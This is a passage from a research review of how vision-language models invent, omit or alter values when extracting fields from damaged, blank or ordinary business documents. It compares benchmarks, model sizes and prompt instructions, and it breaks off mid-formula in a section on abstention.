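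The last row of the table gives results for a pipeline in which the document VLM PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 transcribes the image and GPT-5.1 answers from the transcript. GPT-5.1 did better when it received the image directly, on both clean and damaged pages. Errors in the transcript are a likely reason, since GPT-5.1 could not correct them without the image. However, the researchers tried only one transcription model.

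These figures measure lost accuracy, not how often models invented values. The questions require reasoning, so some wrong answers will be errors in logic or arithmetic. The models were also instructed to output only the answer, which discouraged them from reporting that something was illegible.

Real forms show a similar loss. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini on scanned psychological assessments. Accuracy was above 90% on most of the cognitive tests, and hallucination was the second most frequent cause of error. The paper also cites two earlier studies of medical paperwork. In one, accuracy on transfusion reports was 92.0% overall and 87.5% on faint, corrected or ambiguous handwriting. In the other, accuracy for the immediate cause of death on death certificates was 86.3% overall and 75.7% when the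 entry was handwritten.

### Values that nobody could read

Inventions are easier to count when the damage leaves nothing to read, because any specific answer is then a guess. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) built a document benchmark on this principle in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*. The benchmark, DocHallu, has 2,671 pairs of original and damaged images across three tasks. They define "perceptual hallucination" as generating information as if the model had seen it when the visual evidence is damaged or absent, so the term covers both illegible values and values that were never there.

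Every model tested invented content, and did so more often for numbers than for text. This is a problem for invoices, where the numbers matter most and context helps least. The surrounding words may be enough to infer a blurred "Subtotal", but not a blurred 1,070.42. Gardella and colleagues make the same argument about names and dates in the Uruguayan archive.

Rates for individual models are available for charts. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels and values in figures from scientific papers, then asked eight models about them. Human reviewers confirmed that the blurred text could not be inferred from the rest of the figure. When the hidden label in one figure was "Academic Funding", GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the chart.

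The second column below gives the share of these questions for which the model acknowledged that it could not see the text clearly. The other two columns score answers to questions about things that were never in the figure, on a scale from 0 (the model accepted the false premise or made something up) to 1 (the model resisted the premise).

| Model | Acknowledged blurred text | Data the figure doesn't contain | Chart element that doesn't exist |
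|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8% | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 7% | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7% | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5% | 0.56 | 0.04 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 described undamaged figures almost equally well, scoring 90.2 and 91.6 out of 100, so reading skill did not predict whether a model would abstain. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases and acknowledged the blur in 8%, so some of its responses must have done both. Acknowledging the blur alongside an invented value is little help in extraction, because the software may keep the value and drop the caveat.

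When the text could not be inferred from the rest of the figure, only 5% to 14% of the models' guesses were correct. When the researchers blurred something that a reader could infer, such as one number in a regular series along an axis, 14% to 66% were correct, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. A reasonable policy would be to answer when the text can be inferred and abstain when it can't, and only Gemini came close to doing this.

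The form of the request also mattered. GPT-5.2 mentioned the blurred text in 23% of its free descriptions of a figure, but in only 8% of its answers to direct questions. Oamen and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful pushes them to give a definite answer when someone asks for one. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, mentioning the blur in 59% of free descriptions and 71% of direct answers. Key information extraction consists entirely of direct questions, so GPT-5.2's pattern is more worrying for this use.

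### Is the vision encoder to blame?

Hwang and colleagues investigated where the inventions arise with activation patching, a method for finding which parts of a network carry a piece of information. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version for VLMs that runs the model three times on the same question:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the intact image, and the researchers store its internal values.
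2. In the corrupt run, they add enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce the model's accuracy to chance.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the corrupt run but restore one component to its clean value.

For each run, they calculate Δ, the model's raw score for the correct token minus its score for an incorrect one. The effect of the component is

IE = Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt.

Suppose the correct digit is 8 and the rival is 3. If Δ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupt run and 2.5 after patching, then IE is 4.5. Corruption lowered Δ by 6 in total, so restoring this one component recovered three quarters of the loss. (The figures are made up.)

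DocHallu's pairs suit this method because the original image can be used for the clean run and the damaged image for the corrupt run. Hwang and colleagues conclude that invented values are strongly associated with errors that start in the vision encoder and grow as the model produces text.

If a stain covers a digit, no encoder can recover it. Copying the encoder's internal values from the intact page (patching) supplies the missing digit, so the answer should improve however well the encoder works. The improvement is therefore limited evidence that the encoder is at fault. Patching can show where information about the digit enters the model, but not why the model returned a number instead of abstaining.

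In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) studied that second problem using 1,404 pairs of simulated physics videos. The videos in each pair differ in one detail, which makes the outcome impossible to determine in one of them. The best of 16 VLMs scored 0.292 on a measure that requires a model both to answer the questions it can and to abstain from the rest.

Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could nevertheless tell answerable videos from unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers could also make the model abstain, or stop it from abstaining, by shifting its internal state at a single layer in a particular direction. This is causal evidence because they intervened on the internal state, as Ortu and colleagues did when they steered models between relying on the image and relying on stored knowledge.

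The two findings are compatible because damage can remove the value before it reaches the language model, while the model still detects that something is missing and answers anyway. If documents work like the physics videos, a better encoder would help with faint but readable text but do little about missing values. Nobody has yet run the TRAPSBench probes on damaged invoices.

Hwang and colleagues also used a language model to filter out invented answers, which reduced users' exposure to them by 36% on average and by 88% at best. Exposure alone is not enough to judge a filter, because one that rejected every answer would reduce it by 100%. A business would also need to know how many correct values the filter removes.

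### Values that were never on the page

The models that Oamen and colleagues tested were much better at declining to give data that a figure had never contained than at acknowledging blurred text. A typical question about absent data asked for the statistical significance of a difference in a plain bar chart. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 out of 1 on the absent-data questions but acknowledged blurred text in only 8% of cases. Pramono and colleagues found a similar gap. Models detected an impossible question about four times as readily when its text revealed the problem as when the visual evidence was missing.

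An empty purchase-order box is probably harder than those questions, because the form and the schema both imply that a purchase order exists. It is closer to the questions in the table's last column, which presuppose a chart element that doesn't exist, for instance by asking how a result compares with a benchmark line that isn't on the chart. Every model did worse on these questions, and Gemma-3-27B's score fell from 0.93 to 0.17.

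*InSight-doc* (2026), which describes a system for reading long documents, collected 5,812 questions that its documents could not answer. Qwen3-VL-32B failed to abstain properly on 1,614 of them (28%), and these were kept as training examples. This was a filtering step, not a controlled test. Some of the labels are doubtful because the paper treated a question about a research poster as unanswerable if GPT-5's answer from the poster did not match the original one.

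Sometimes the whole document is missing, because an upload fails and the model receives a blank page, or because someone attaches the wrong invoice. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) with 1,000 questions from ten domains, including documents and medical scans. They asked each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. Before any extra training, ten models answered as if they had the right image in 45% to 88% of the black-image and wrong-image cases.

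Ahmed and colleagues trace the failure to ordinary training, and give two reasons. The first concerns models that ignore the image. If Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, the best possible model that ignores the image has a training loss only

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

higher than the best model that uses it. H measures uncertainty about the answer, so the difference is how much the image reduces that uncertainty. If most questions have guessable answers, ignoring the image costs almost nothing. The second reason is that ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in training penalises a confident answer to one.

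The second reason is much more convincing for extraction. Nobody can guess R7K-41830-Q from the words "What is the invoice number?", so a model that ignored the image would do very badly in training. But a model can read every invoice number correctly in training without learning what to do when there isn't one.

The researchers' experiments also support the second reason. They first trained the model to match questions with the right images. They then showed it each question with the right image and with the three faulty ones, for which the correct response is to decline. The full procedure reduced the rate of unsupported answers to between 3% and 18%. The faulty images made the difference, since general training in refusing did not have the same effect. A version of the first stage that followed their theory more closely left the rate almost unchanged on its own.

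After training, none of the models still answered from a black image. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images from the same domain, as if someone had attached another supplier's invoice. These results are also the least certain, because the two annotators who checked a sample disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 black images.

Training also made the model decline questions it should have answered. Across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point, one model wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions about the right image. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices are the wrong document. At the rates above, an untrained model would invent values for 9 to 18 of them, and a trained one for at most 4. But the trained model would also decline to answer for between 34 and 245 of the 980 good invoices. A clerk could fill in those gaps, but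 at the upper end would have to retype values from a quarter of the good invoices.

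## How often are extracted fields wrong on ordinary documents, and does model size help?

On clean one-page forms, the best model in a March 2026 test got 2% of the fields wrong. On real delivery notes and financial documents, models of a similar age scored 50 to 77 out of 100. Both results combine invented, skipped, misread and misplaced values. Field-extraction benchmarks usually publish one overall score, and none of the four discussed here reports how often models invent values for blank fields.

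*VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on US government forms. Two unrelated benchmarks are called *ExtractBench*. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues released one in February 2026, with a few long or complex documents, and Zhang and colleagues released the other in July, with a wider range of business files. *OCR or Not?* (March 2026) used internal supply-chain and finance documents from the software company SAP.

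| Benchmark | Documents | Score | Best | Worst | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAREX, March 2026 | 1,777 one-page forms | Exact match | 98.0% | 9.7% | Empty fields, for two small models |
| ExtractBench, February 2026 | 35 documents of up to 218 pages | Fields passed | 6.9% | 2.5% | None |
| ExtractBench, July 2026 | 370 documents of up to 192 pages | F1 | 95.6 | 47.9 | None for single fields |
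| OCR or Not?, March 2026 | About 1,000 business documents | F1, image input | 76.8 | 50.1 | Ranking of error types only |

F1 here combines precision and recall over field values, not words. The rows can't be compared with each other. The 6.9%, for example, is low mainly because the models often returned nothing a program could read.

### Clean forms with known answers

Barzelay and colleagues built their test from forms filled in by software, so nobody had to transcribe the answers. They started with blank fillable PDFs and put a unique placeholder, such as TXT_042, in every box. A language model then wrote a schema naming each form's fields, and the placeholders showed which box each name referred to. Software replaced the placeholders with realistic made-up values and rendered the page. The researchers therefore know every value exactly, although the language model sometimes matched a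 value to the wrong field name. After automated checks, an audit by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their own review, they estimate that about 98.5% of the reference answers are right.

Some values were too long for their boxes and were cut off, so one page shows "Departmen" instead of the longer word the software had written. The reference answer is also "Departmen", so a model that completes the word gets the field wrong. This is a small, unintended test of whether models alter printed text, but the paper doesn't include a count of how often they failed it.

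| Model | Fields correct | Forms with every field correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.6% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 64.3% |
| NuExtract 2.0 2B | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 85.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 34.2% | 29.3% |
| InternVL3.5 1B | 28.2% | 11.2% |
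| Qwen2-VL 2B | 9.7% | 4.3% |

An average form has about 12 scored fields, so even a 2% error rate left Gemini 2.5 Pro with at least one error on 17% of the forms. Barzelay and colleagues audited a sample and attribute 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of that 2.0% error rate to problems in the reference annotations.

Strong and weak models differed most on monetary amounts and email addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of monetary values and 99% of email addresses right, while InternVL3.5 2B got 82% of each. The gap was below ten points for ZIP codes and state abbreviations.

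The researchers also scored the answers with ANLS, which gives partial credit for near-matches, such as answers with a misread digit, a dropped hyphen or a shortened name. ANLS and exact-match scores differ by only 2.4 points on average, so the researchers conclude that most errors were complete misses. But that average includes weak models whose output was mostly unusable. GPT-4o scored 94.8% on exact match and 97.1% on ANLS, so partial credit recovered 2.3 of the 5.2 points it had lost. Because each near-match earns less than full credit, near-matches must make up more than 44% of GPT-4o's errors.

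Barzelay and colleagues derived the schemas from boxes they had filled, so a model had little opportunity to invent a value for an empty one. Two small models from the company H2O.ai returned correctly structured output but omitted many values. The version with 800 million parameters left 52% of fields empty, and the version with 2 billion left 27% empty. Both did worse on fields near the end of the schema. The smaller one was 2.1 times as accurate on the first quarter of the fields as on the last quarter.

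If those rates cover all scored fields, they allow a rough separation of omissions from wrong values.

| Model | Correct | Empty | Wrong value | Share of returned values that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2OVL Mississippi 800M | 34.2% | 52% | 13.8% | 29% |
| H2OVL Mississippi 2B | 61.3% | 27% | 11.7% | 16% |

Most of the larger model's advantage came from leaving fewer fields blank. The share of all fields with a wrong value barely changed.

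### Correct values in unusable output

A model can read a form correctly and still return output that other software cannot use. On VAREX, Qwen3-VL 2B often extracted the right values but wrapped them in parts of the schema it had been given, so the scoring program could not find them. InternVL3.5 1B more often returned the schema itself, with a description such as "Name of the laboratory" where the laboratory's name should have been. Barzelay and colleagues call both failures schema echo.

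The trigger was a common feature of JSON Schema that lets a schema define a group of fields, such as an address, once and refer to that definition elsewhere. The affected models returned unusable output for 2% to 3% of simple schemas, but for 68% to 69% of schemas with such references. To test the cause, the researchers replaced each reference with the full definition. On the affected forms, accuracy rose from 27.4% to 91.8% for Qwen3-VL 2B and from 22.3% to 73.9% for InternVL3.5 1B. Most of the two models' apparent extraction errors on these forms were therefore formatting errors.

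NuExtract 2.0, a version of Qwen2-VL 2B fine-tuned for extraction, scored 90.8%, while the original scored 9.7%. Barzelay and colleagues credit the fine-tuning, but NuExtract also received its own template format instead of the standard schema. The H2O.ai models received a template too and never echoed it, so the change of format may explain part of the 81-point gain.

Larger models failed in a different way on the February ExtractBench, often returning invalid output. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a PDF of each document and the schema to fill in. The documents were credit agreements, research papers, résumés, sports results, and the quarterly and annual reports that US companies file with their regulator. The models returned valid output in 107 of 210 attempts, and in none of the attempts on the company filings, whose schema has 369 fields.

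The benchmark gives an invalid output zero for every field, so that 0% does not measure how accurately the model read the filings. In 20 of the 42 attempts, the researchers recorded the fault as a trailing comma, as in {"total": "1,284.50",}. Strict JSON forbids a comma before a closing bracket, but software could easily remove it. Nobody knows how many values in those 20 outputs were right. In another 19 attempts, the model returned nothing that a program could parse.

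The filings account for 84% of the fields, so their zeros lower the overall average from 28.0% to 4.6%. The two Claude models also could not process any of the ten credit agreements, because Anthropic's service rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages.

Ferguson and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.9% on valid outputs alone, but by their published counts, 844 of the 1,874 schema fields in the 107 valid outputs passed, or 45%. The two calculations probably count different fields. By the published counts, accuracy was 84% on credit agreements and 14% on sports results. The sports schema consists mostly of nested lists, and a list can fail even if most of the names and times in it are right.

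Neither percentage measures verbatim copying. Identifiers must match exactly, but amounts may differ slightly, and a language model checks whether some text fields mean the same as the reference. It might well accept "Halcyon Paints" when the reference is "Halcyonn Paynts". The paper distinguishes omission from hallucination but reports no rate for either.

### A wider range of business files

The July ExtractBench covers 67 types of document, including invoices, tax returns, insurance valuations and scanned oil-and-gas forms. Its scoring suits extraction better because it requires exact matches after standardising dates and spaces, with a few listed exceptions. Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose product LlamaExtract ranked first, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. For many real documents, they accepted a value as the reference when several extraction systems agreed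 on it, which would hide any mistake those systems share. People checked every field on the scanned forms.

In the table, short documents have up to 10 pages and long ones have more than 50. The last column counts the documents for which the system returned no usable output. These documents score zero.

| System | F1, all | F1, short | F1, long | No usable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 0 |
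| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 0 |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4 | 94.2 | 92.0 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 87.3 | 93.1 | 26.8 | 17 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8 | 87.9 | 27.9 | 43 |
| Lift 9B | 77.3 | 87.2 | 25.3 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 74.9 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.2 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 67 |
| NuExtract3 | 47.9 | 54.4 | 8.9 | 14 |

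Codex and Claude Code are agents that can inspect the file repeatedly and write programs to process it. Qwen, Gemini, Lift, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemma and NuExtract3 answered directly.

Missing output explains much of the gap between some systems. Claude Code averages about 95.9 and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 90.3 when each is scored only on the documents for which it returned output. These averages overstate both systems' overall performance because they leave out many of the largest schemas, but they are closer to the accuracy of the values a user would receive.

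On long documents, systems that answered directly mostly dropped records. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a precision of 83.7% and a recall of 26.5%, so the values it returned were usually right, but most of the expected ones were missing. Someone importing a list of 3,000 holdings might notice that it ends early, but a few missing rows in the middle would be much harder to spot.

For fields that appear only once, F1 does not distinguish between kinds of error, such as invented and omitted values. Suppose a schema has 100 such fields, 40 of them blank on the page. One model invents values for 10 of the blank fields, another omits 10 legible values, and neither makes any other errors. Both score 90, although their invention rates are 25% and 0%. A model that returned null for every field would score 40. The July scores therefore can't show how often models invent values for blank fields.

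Large schemas were less of a barrier than in February. Codex and Qwen3.6 returned output for all 35 documents whose schemas had more than 150 fields, with Codex scoring 90.3 and Qwen3.6 scoring 87.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of them. Eighteen of the 35 were tax-return bundles with over 1,300 fields each. Many of those fields belong to tax schedules that the bundle may not include, and models earn credit for correctly returning null, so a high score requires copying fewer values than the number of fields suggests.

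Zhang and colleagues also publish some individual answers. One document is a statement of approved and denied claims from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme. GPT-5.4 Nano gave a patient's name as "RECIPIENT NAME", the column heading, and assigned one claim's $716 to another. Datalab, an extraction service, copied "APPROVES" into a status field that should have been null. Claude Code left out two legible amounts. The researchers chose these fields as illustrations, so these examples do not show how common each error is.

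On a poor scan of a bankruptcy service list, Lift 9B changed a street address from "Philadelphia Pike" to "Philadelphia Pkwy". Codex dropped spaces and garbled an email domain into "ALTOHNV.COM". A clerk would probably catch the garbled domain, but "Pkwy" is an ordinary abbreviation for "Parkway" and gives no reason to check the scan.

The newest models in these benchmarks are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Zhang and colleagues ran in June and July 2026. Developers have since released newer models, including the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 that *DiploMat* tested on false equations. A newer model may well make fewer errors on invoices, but the equation results show that it can still replace what is printed with something more plausible.

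### Business documents at SAP

The SAP study is the closest of the four to everyday office work. Its documents come from many countries, are written in many languages, and contain line items, stacked table cells and inconsistent headings. The table gives results for models that received only the page images.

| Model | Supply chain | Finance | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.3 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
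| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 75.2 | 73.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.9 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 77.9 | 65.1 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.5 | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0 | 69.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.3 | 64.9 | 66.6 |
| Pixtral Large | 68.7 | 57.4 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.8 | 56.4 | 50.1 |

Two of these models were also tested on VAREX, where GPT-4o got 94.8% of the fields right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 97.3%. The scoring differs, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 25 points between the two tests. VAREX uses typed English forms, with field names taken from the labels on each page. SAP's documents are harder to read, and their schema follows the company's own conventions, which a model may not have learned.

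In one of the published errors, the page has the item number "002" and the model returned "002", but the reference answer is "2". The paper attributes this to the model misunderstanding the format, although the model copied the page exactly. If the scoring treated many cases this way, the F1 scores understate verbatim accuracy.

The researchers sorted the errors into three groups. Text misinterpretation means failing to connect the text with the right field, such as returning a quantity of 1 where the table has "8.00 Pcs". Image-to-text errors are mistakes in reading. Schema ambiguity is confusion over what a field refers to, and includes taking values from neighbouring rows. Models made the fewest errors overall when they received only images. Adding OCR text reduced reading errors but made models confuse fields more often. None of the groups corresponds to invented or omitted values.

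The labels are also uncertain, because language models wrote the explanations and software grouped similar ones. In one example, the part number "KL-840I" became "KL-8401". The researchers attribute this to the resemblance between I and 1, but the generated explanation is that the model confused a quantity with an item number. In another example, a table lists item 1 with a quantity of 7 and item 8 with a quantity of 13. The model returned item 8 instead of 1, and a quantity of 7 instead of 13. The generated explanation is that the OCR text ran the two columns together, but the same mismatches would appear if the model had listed the two rows in the opposite order.

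The oddest error replaced the M, H and X in the product code "MHX-1147Y" with the Greek capitals Mu, Eta and Chi. The two codes look the same on screen, so a clerk comparing the output with the scan would approve it, but a search of the product database for the extracted code would find nothing.

### Larger models in the same family

Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences in training and design. The table lists scores from smaller to larger models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of these models, so the table orders theirs by product tier, and the tiers are not always from the same release.

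| Family | Benchmark | Models, smaller to larger | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | VAREX | 2B, 8B | 34.2, 96.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | VAREX | 1B, 2B | 28.2, 85.6 |
| Llama 4 | VAREX | Scout, Maverick | 94.3, 95.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | VAREX | Flash, Pro | 97.3, 98.0 |
| GPT-4o | OCR or Not? | mini, full | 66.6, 70.1 |
| Gemini 3 | ExtractBench, February | Flash, Pro | 6.9, 5.5 |
| GPT | ExtractBench, July | 5.4 Nano, 5.4 Mini, 5.5 | 74.9, 85.2, 88.7 |
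| Gemini | ExtractBench, July | Flash Lite, Flash, Pro | 79.6, 79.8, 78.2 |
| Claude | ExtractBench, July | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 29.9, 31.5, 30.1 |

The two largest jumps come mostly from larger models returning output in a usable format more often. On the forms where Qwen3-VL 2B returned usable output, it got 91.5% of the fields right, about five points behind the 8B model. InternVL3.5 1B got 72.7% on its usable forms, compared with 85.6% for the 2B version on all forms. Size improved extraction in both families, but by much less than the overall scores suggest.

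Format and service limits also make the top models harder to compare. In February, Gemini 3 Flash beat Pro because it returned valid output for 25 of the 35 documents, while Pro did so for 21. Their accuracy on valid output was almost identical, at 74.7% and 74.8% by the paper's calculation. The low Claude scores in July can't reflect reading ability alone, since Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 on the same files. The most likely reason is rejected documents, which count as zero.

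GPT is the only family in the July comparison whose score rose at every step. Moving from Nano to Mini added 10.3 points and raised the cost per page from 0.21 to 0.72 cents. Moving from Mini to GPT-5.5 added 3.5 points and raised the cost per page to 6.86 cents.

The SAP researchers conclude that larger models do better, but most of their evidence comes from models that read OCR text without the image. When the Gemini models were given only OCR text, their scores rose with size from 57% to 74%. When they were given images, their scores were fairly close together. The researchers suggest that even the smaller Gemini models already read images well.

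A larger model is not necessarily more reliable on poor images either. Barzelay and colleagues repeated their test at 50 dots per inch, a quarter of the original resolution. Qwen3-VL 8B's score fell from 96.6% to 56.9% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 95.6% to 57.3%, while the much smaller InternVL3.5 2B fell only from 85.6% to 80.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 1.7 points.

Some of the low-resolution errors would be easy to miss. On an application about lost savings bonds, Qwen3-VL 8B turned the customer number DPM-2020-16514 into DPM-2020-18514. Maverick changed an issue date from 22 to 20 May. Ministral 14B changed the surname "Jaimes" to "James", which could be a misreading or a rewriting. All three models had read every field on that form correctly at full resolution.

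### Larger models and altered text

The best comparison of model sizes for rewriting comes from FaithC4, the test in which Lee and colleagues altered about 5% of the characters on a page. They ran nine models from two Qwen families on the English pages. The table gives each model's word error rate (WER) on unaltered pages and how many percentage points it rises on altered ones. These figures differ from the main FaithC4 results for the same models, so they can be compared only with each other.

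| Model | WER, unaltered | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.39% | +1.80 | +1.93 | +1.15 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.42% | +0.97 | +1.00 | +0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.25% | +1.48 | +1.63 | +0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.14% | +1.64 | +1.44 | +0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.17% | +1.44 | +1.35 | +0.78 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.58% | +1.04 | +1.27 | +0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.29% | +2.04 | +2.05 | +1.69 |
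| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.17% | +1.52 | +1.50 | +1.08 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.21% | +1.88 | +1.55 | +0.72 |

Larger models generally read unaltered text better. Lee and colleagues say accuracy improves with every increase in model size, but their table shows three small drops, including one from Qwen3.5 9B to 27B.

Sensitivity to altered text follows no such trend. In both families, the 2B model had the smallest average rise. Lee and colleagues say that the 4B models had the largest, but this is true only of Qwen3-VL. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 0.8B model had the largest rise. On scrambled pages, the 2B models made fewer errors in total than the largest models (1.39% against 1.61% for Qwen3.5, and 1.62% against 2.09% for Qwen3-VL).

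These results don't justify choosing a 2B model. The two 4B models' rises under scrambling are 0.8 and 1.3 points smaller in this table than in the main results. Those differences are unexplained, and they are as large as most of the gaps between model sizes. The table does support the weaker conclusion that going from 4 billion parameters to about 30 billion did not remove the problem.

Lee and colleagues suggest that language ability and visual encoding quality may have competing effects as models grow, but they have not separated the two. They also don't sort errors by type in their size comparison, so it can't show whether a larger model restores the original word more often than a smaller one.

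## Can an instruction in the prompt make a model copy exactly?

An instruction can reduce copying errors but cannot rule them out. The instruction enters a VLM as additional input tokens, which change the probability of each possible continuation without excluding any. In the made-up example where "Paints" was four times as likely as the printed "Paynts", telling the model not to correct spelling might make "Paints" only twice as likely. Software that always picks the most likely continuation would still return "Paints". Excluding "Paints" altogether requires a constraint on the decoder.

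### Clauses in published prompts

Developers usually combine several clauses, each meant to prevent a different failure. These examples come from SAP's prompt for delivery notes, IBM's prompt and schemas for the VAREX forms, and Amazon's prompt for FaithC4.

| Clause | Example | Source | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the document | "Extract only the information present in the document" | *OCR or Not?* | Invention |
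| Copy exactly | "Your output must reflect the exact information present in the document" | *OCR or Not?* | Paraphrase and misreading |
| Do not correct | "do not correct or fix any words" | Lee and colleagues | Rewriting |
| Return null if absent | "Return null for fields you cannot find" | Barzelay and colleagues | Invention in blank fields |
| Skip doubtful fields | "If you have doubts about a field, skip it" | *OCR or Not?* | Guesses at illegible text |
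| Follow the field description | "Name of the individual in charge" | Barzelay and colleagues | Wrong-field answers |

A prompt can also ask the model to quote the line each value came from, although the published text of these three prompts does not. For the Halcyonn Paynts total, the model would return "Total 1,284.50" beside the value. If it mistakenly returned the subtotal, the word "Subtotal" in the quotation would reveal the error. But the model generates the quotation in the same way as the value, so it can invent both.

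Instructions in a prompt can conflict. SAP's prompt requires the exact information on the page, but also requires dates as YYYY-MM-DD and countries and currencies as ISO codes. No answer can meet both requirements for an invoice dated 03/11/2026. The prompt also includes an instruction to interpret abbreviations from context, which may encourage the guessing that the other instructions are meant to prevent.

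Field descriptions can be too general to distinguish one field from another. One VAREX form, a notice about housing for migrant farm workers, has a phone number for the person in charge and a different one for the housing facility. The schema describes both as "Phone number", so the model has to tell them apart by the name of the group each belongs to.

### Telling a model not to correct anything

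The main FaithC4 prompt did not mention errors in the text. In a separate test on English pages, Lee and colleagues added a warning that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and told the model to transcribe everything as it appeared and correct nothing. The table gives the total word error rate (WER) for each kind of page, calculated by adding the reported rise to the WER on clean pages.

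| Model | Prompt | Clean | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Plain | 0.29% | 2.33% | 2.34% | 1.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | No correction | 0.66% | 1.73% | 1.99% | 1.79% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | No correction, reasoning on | 0.29% | 1.50% | 1.81% | 1.55% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Plain | 0.25% | 1.73% | 1.88% | 0.99% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No correction | 0.34% | 1.38% | 1.44% | 0.84% |
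| Qwen3.5-4B | No correction, reasoning on | 0.44% | 1.51% | 1.42% | 0.85% |

Lee and colleagues report that the clause cut the error added by scrambling by roughly 30% to 50%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the added error fell from 2.04 to 1.07 points, but part of that drop came from a higher error rate on clean pages, which rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. The model's total error on scrambled pages fell by about a quarter, from 2.33% to 1.73%. On average, the clause removed three or four errors from a scrambled page and added about two to a clean one.

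At these rates, the clause would reduce Qwen3-VL-4B's total errors only if more than 38% of the pages were as badly scrambled as those in the test. For Qwen3.5-4B, the share would have to be more than about 20%. Few collections of invoices come close to either share.

A user might still prefer the clause, because a silently "corrected" supplier name can do more damage than several visible typos. But Lee and colleagues report only overall error rates for this test, so it is unclear whether the clause stopped the models from restoring original words or reduced other mistakes. They also tested the warning and the instruction together, and someone processing unfamiliar invoices would not know which oddities to warn the model about.

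Lee and colleagues then switched on a setting that lets the models write out their reasoning before they answer. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote none, and Qwen3.5-4B produced only empty reasoning blocks. Because neither model deliberated, the test can't show whether deliberation helps transcription, though the researchers conclude that it doesn't.

The setting changed the results anyway. Qwen3-VL-4B's error on clean pages returned to 0.29%, while Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 0.34% to 0.44%. Since neither model reasoned, something incidental can evidently move these rates by a few tenths of a point. The clause appeared to raise error on clean pages by about that much, so the increase may not be real. The clause's benefit is uncertain too, because Qwen3-VL-4B's plain-prompt results for scrambling differ by more than that benefit between this test and the main one, for unknown reasons.

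### Telling a model that it may decline

Instructions have a much larger effect on abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) introduced MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions. Of these, 553 come from university-level science, engineering and medical questions with images, and 1,526 concern long documents. The researchers made 942 of the questions unanswerable, for example by hiding pages, erasing numbers, or asking about a year the document does not cover.

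They score the two kinds of question separately. The abstention score is

UAC = TN / (TN + AU),

where TN is the number of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained and AU is the number it answered. Accuracy on answerable questions is

AAC = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

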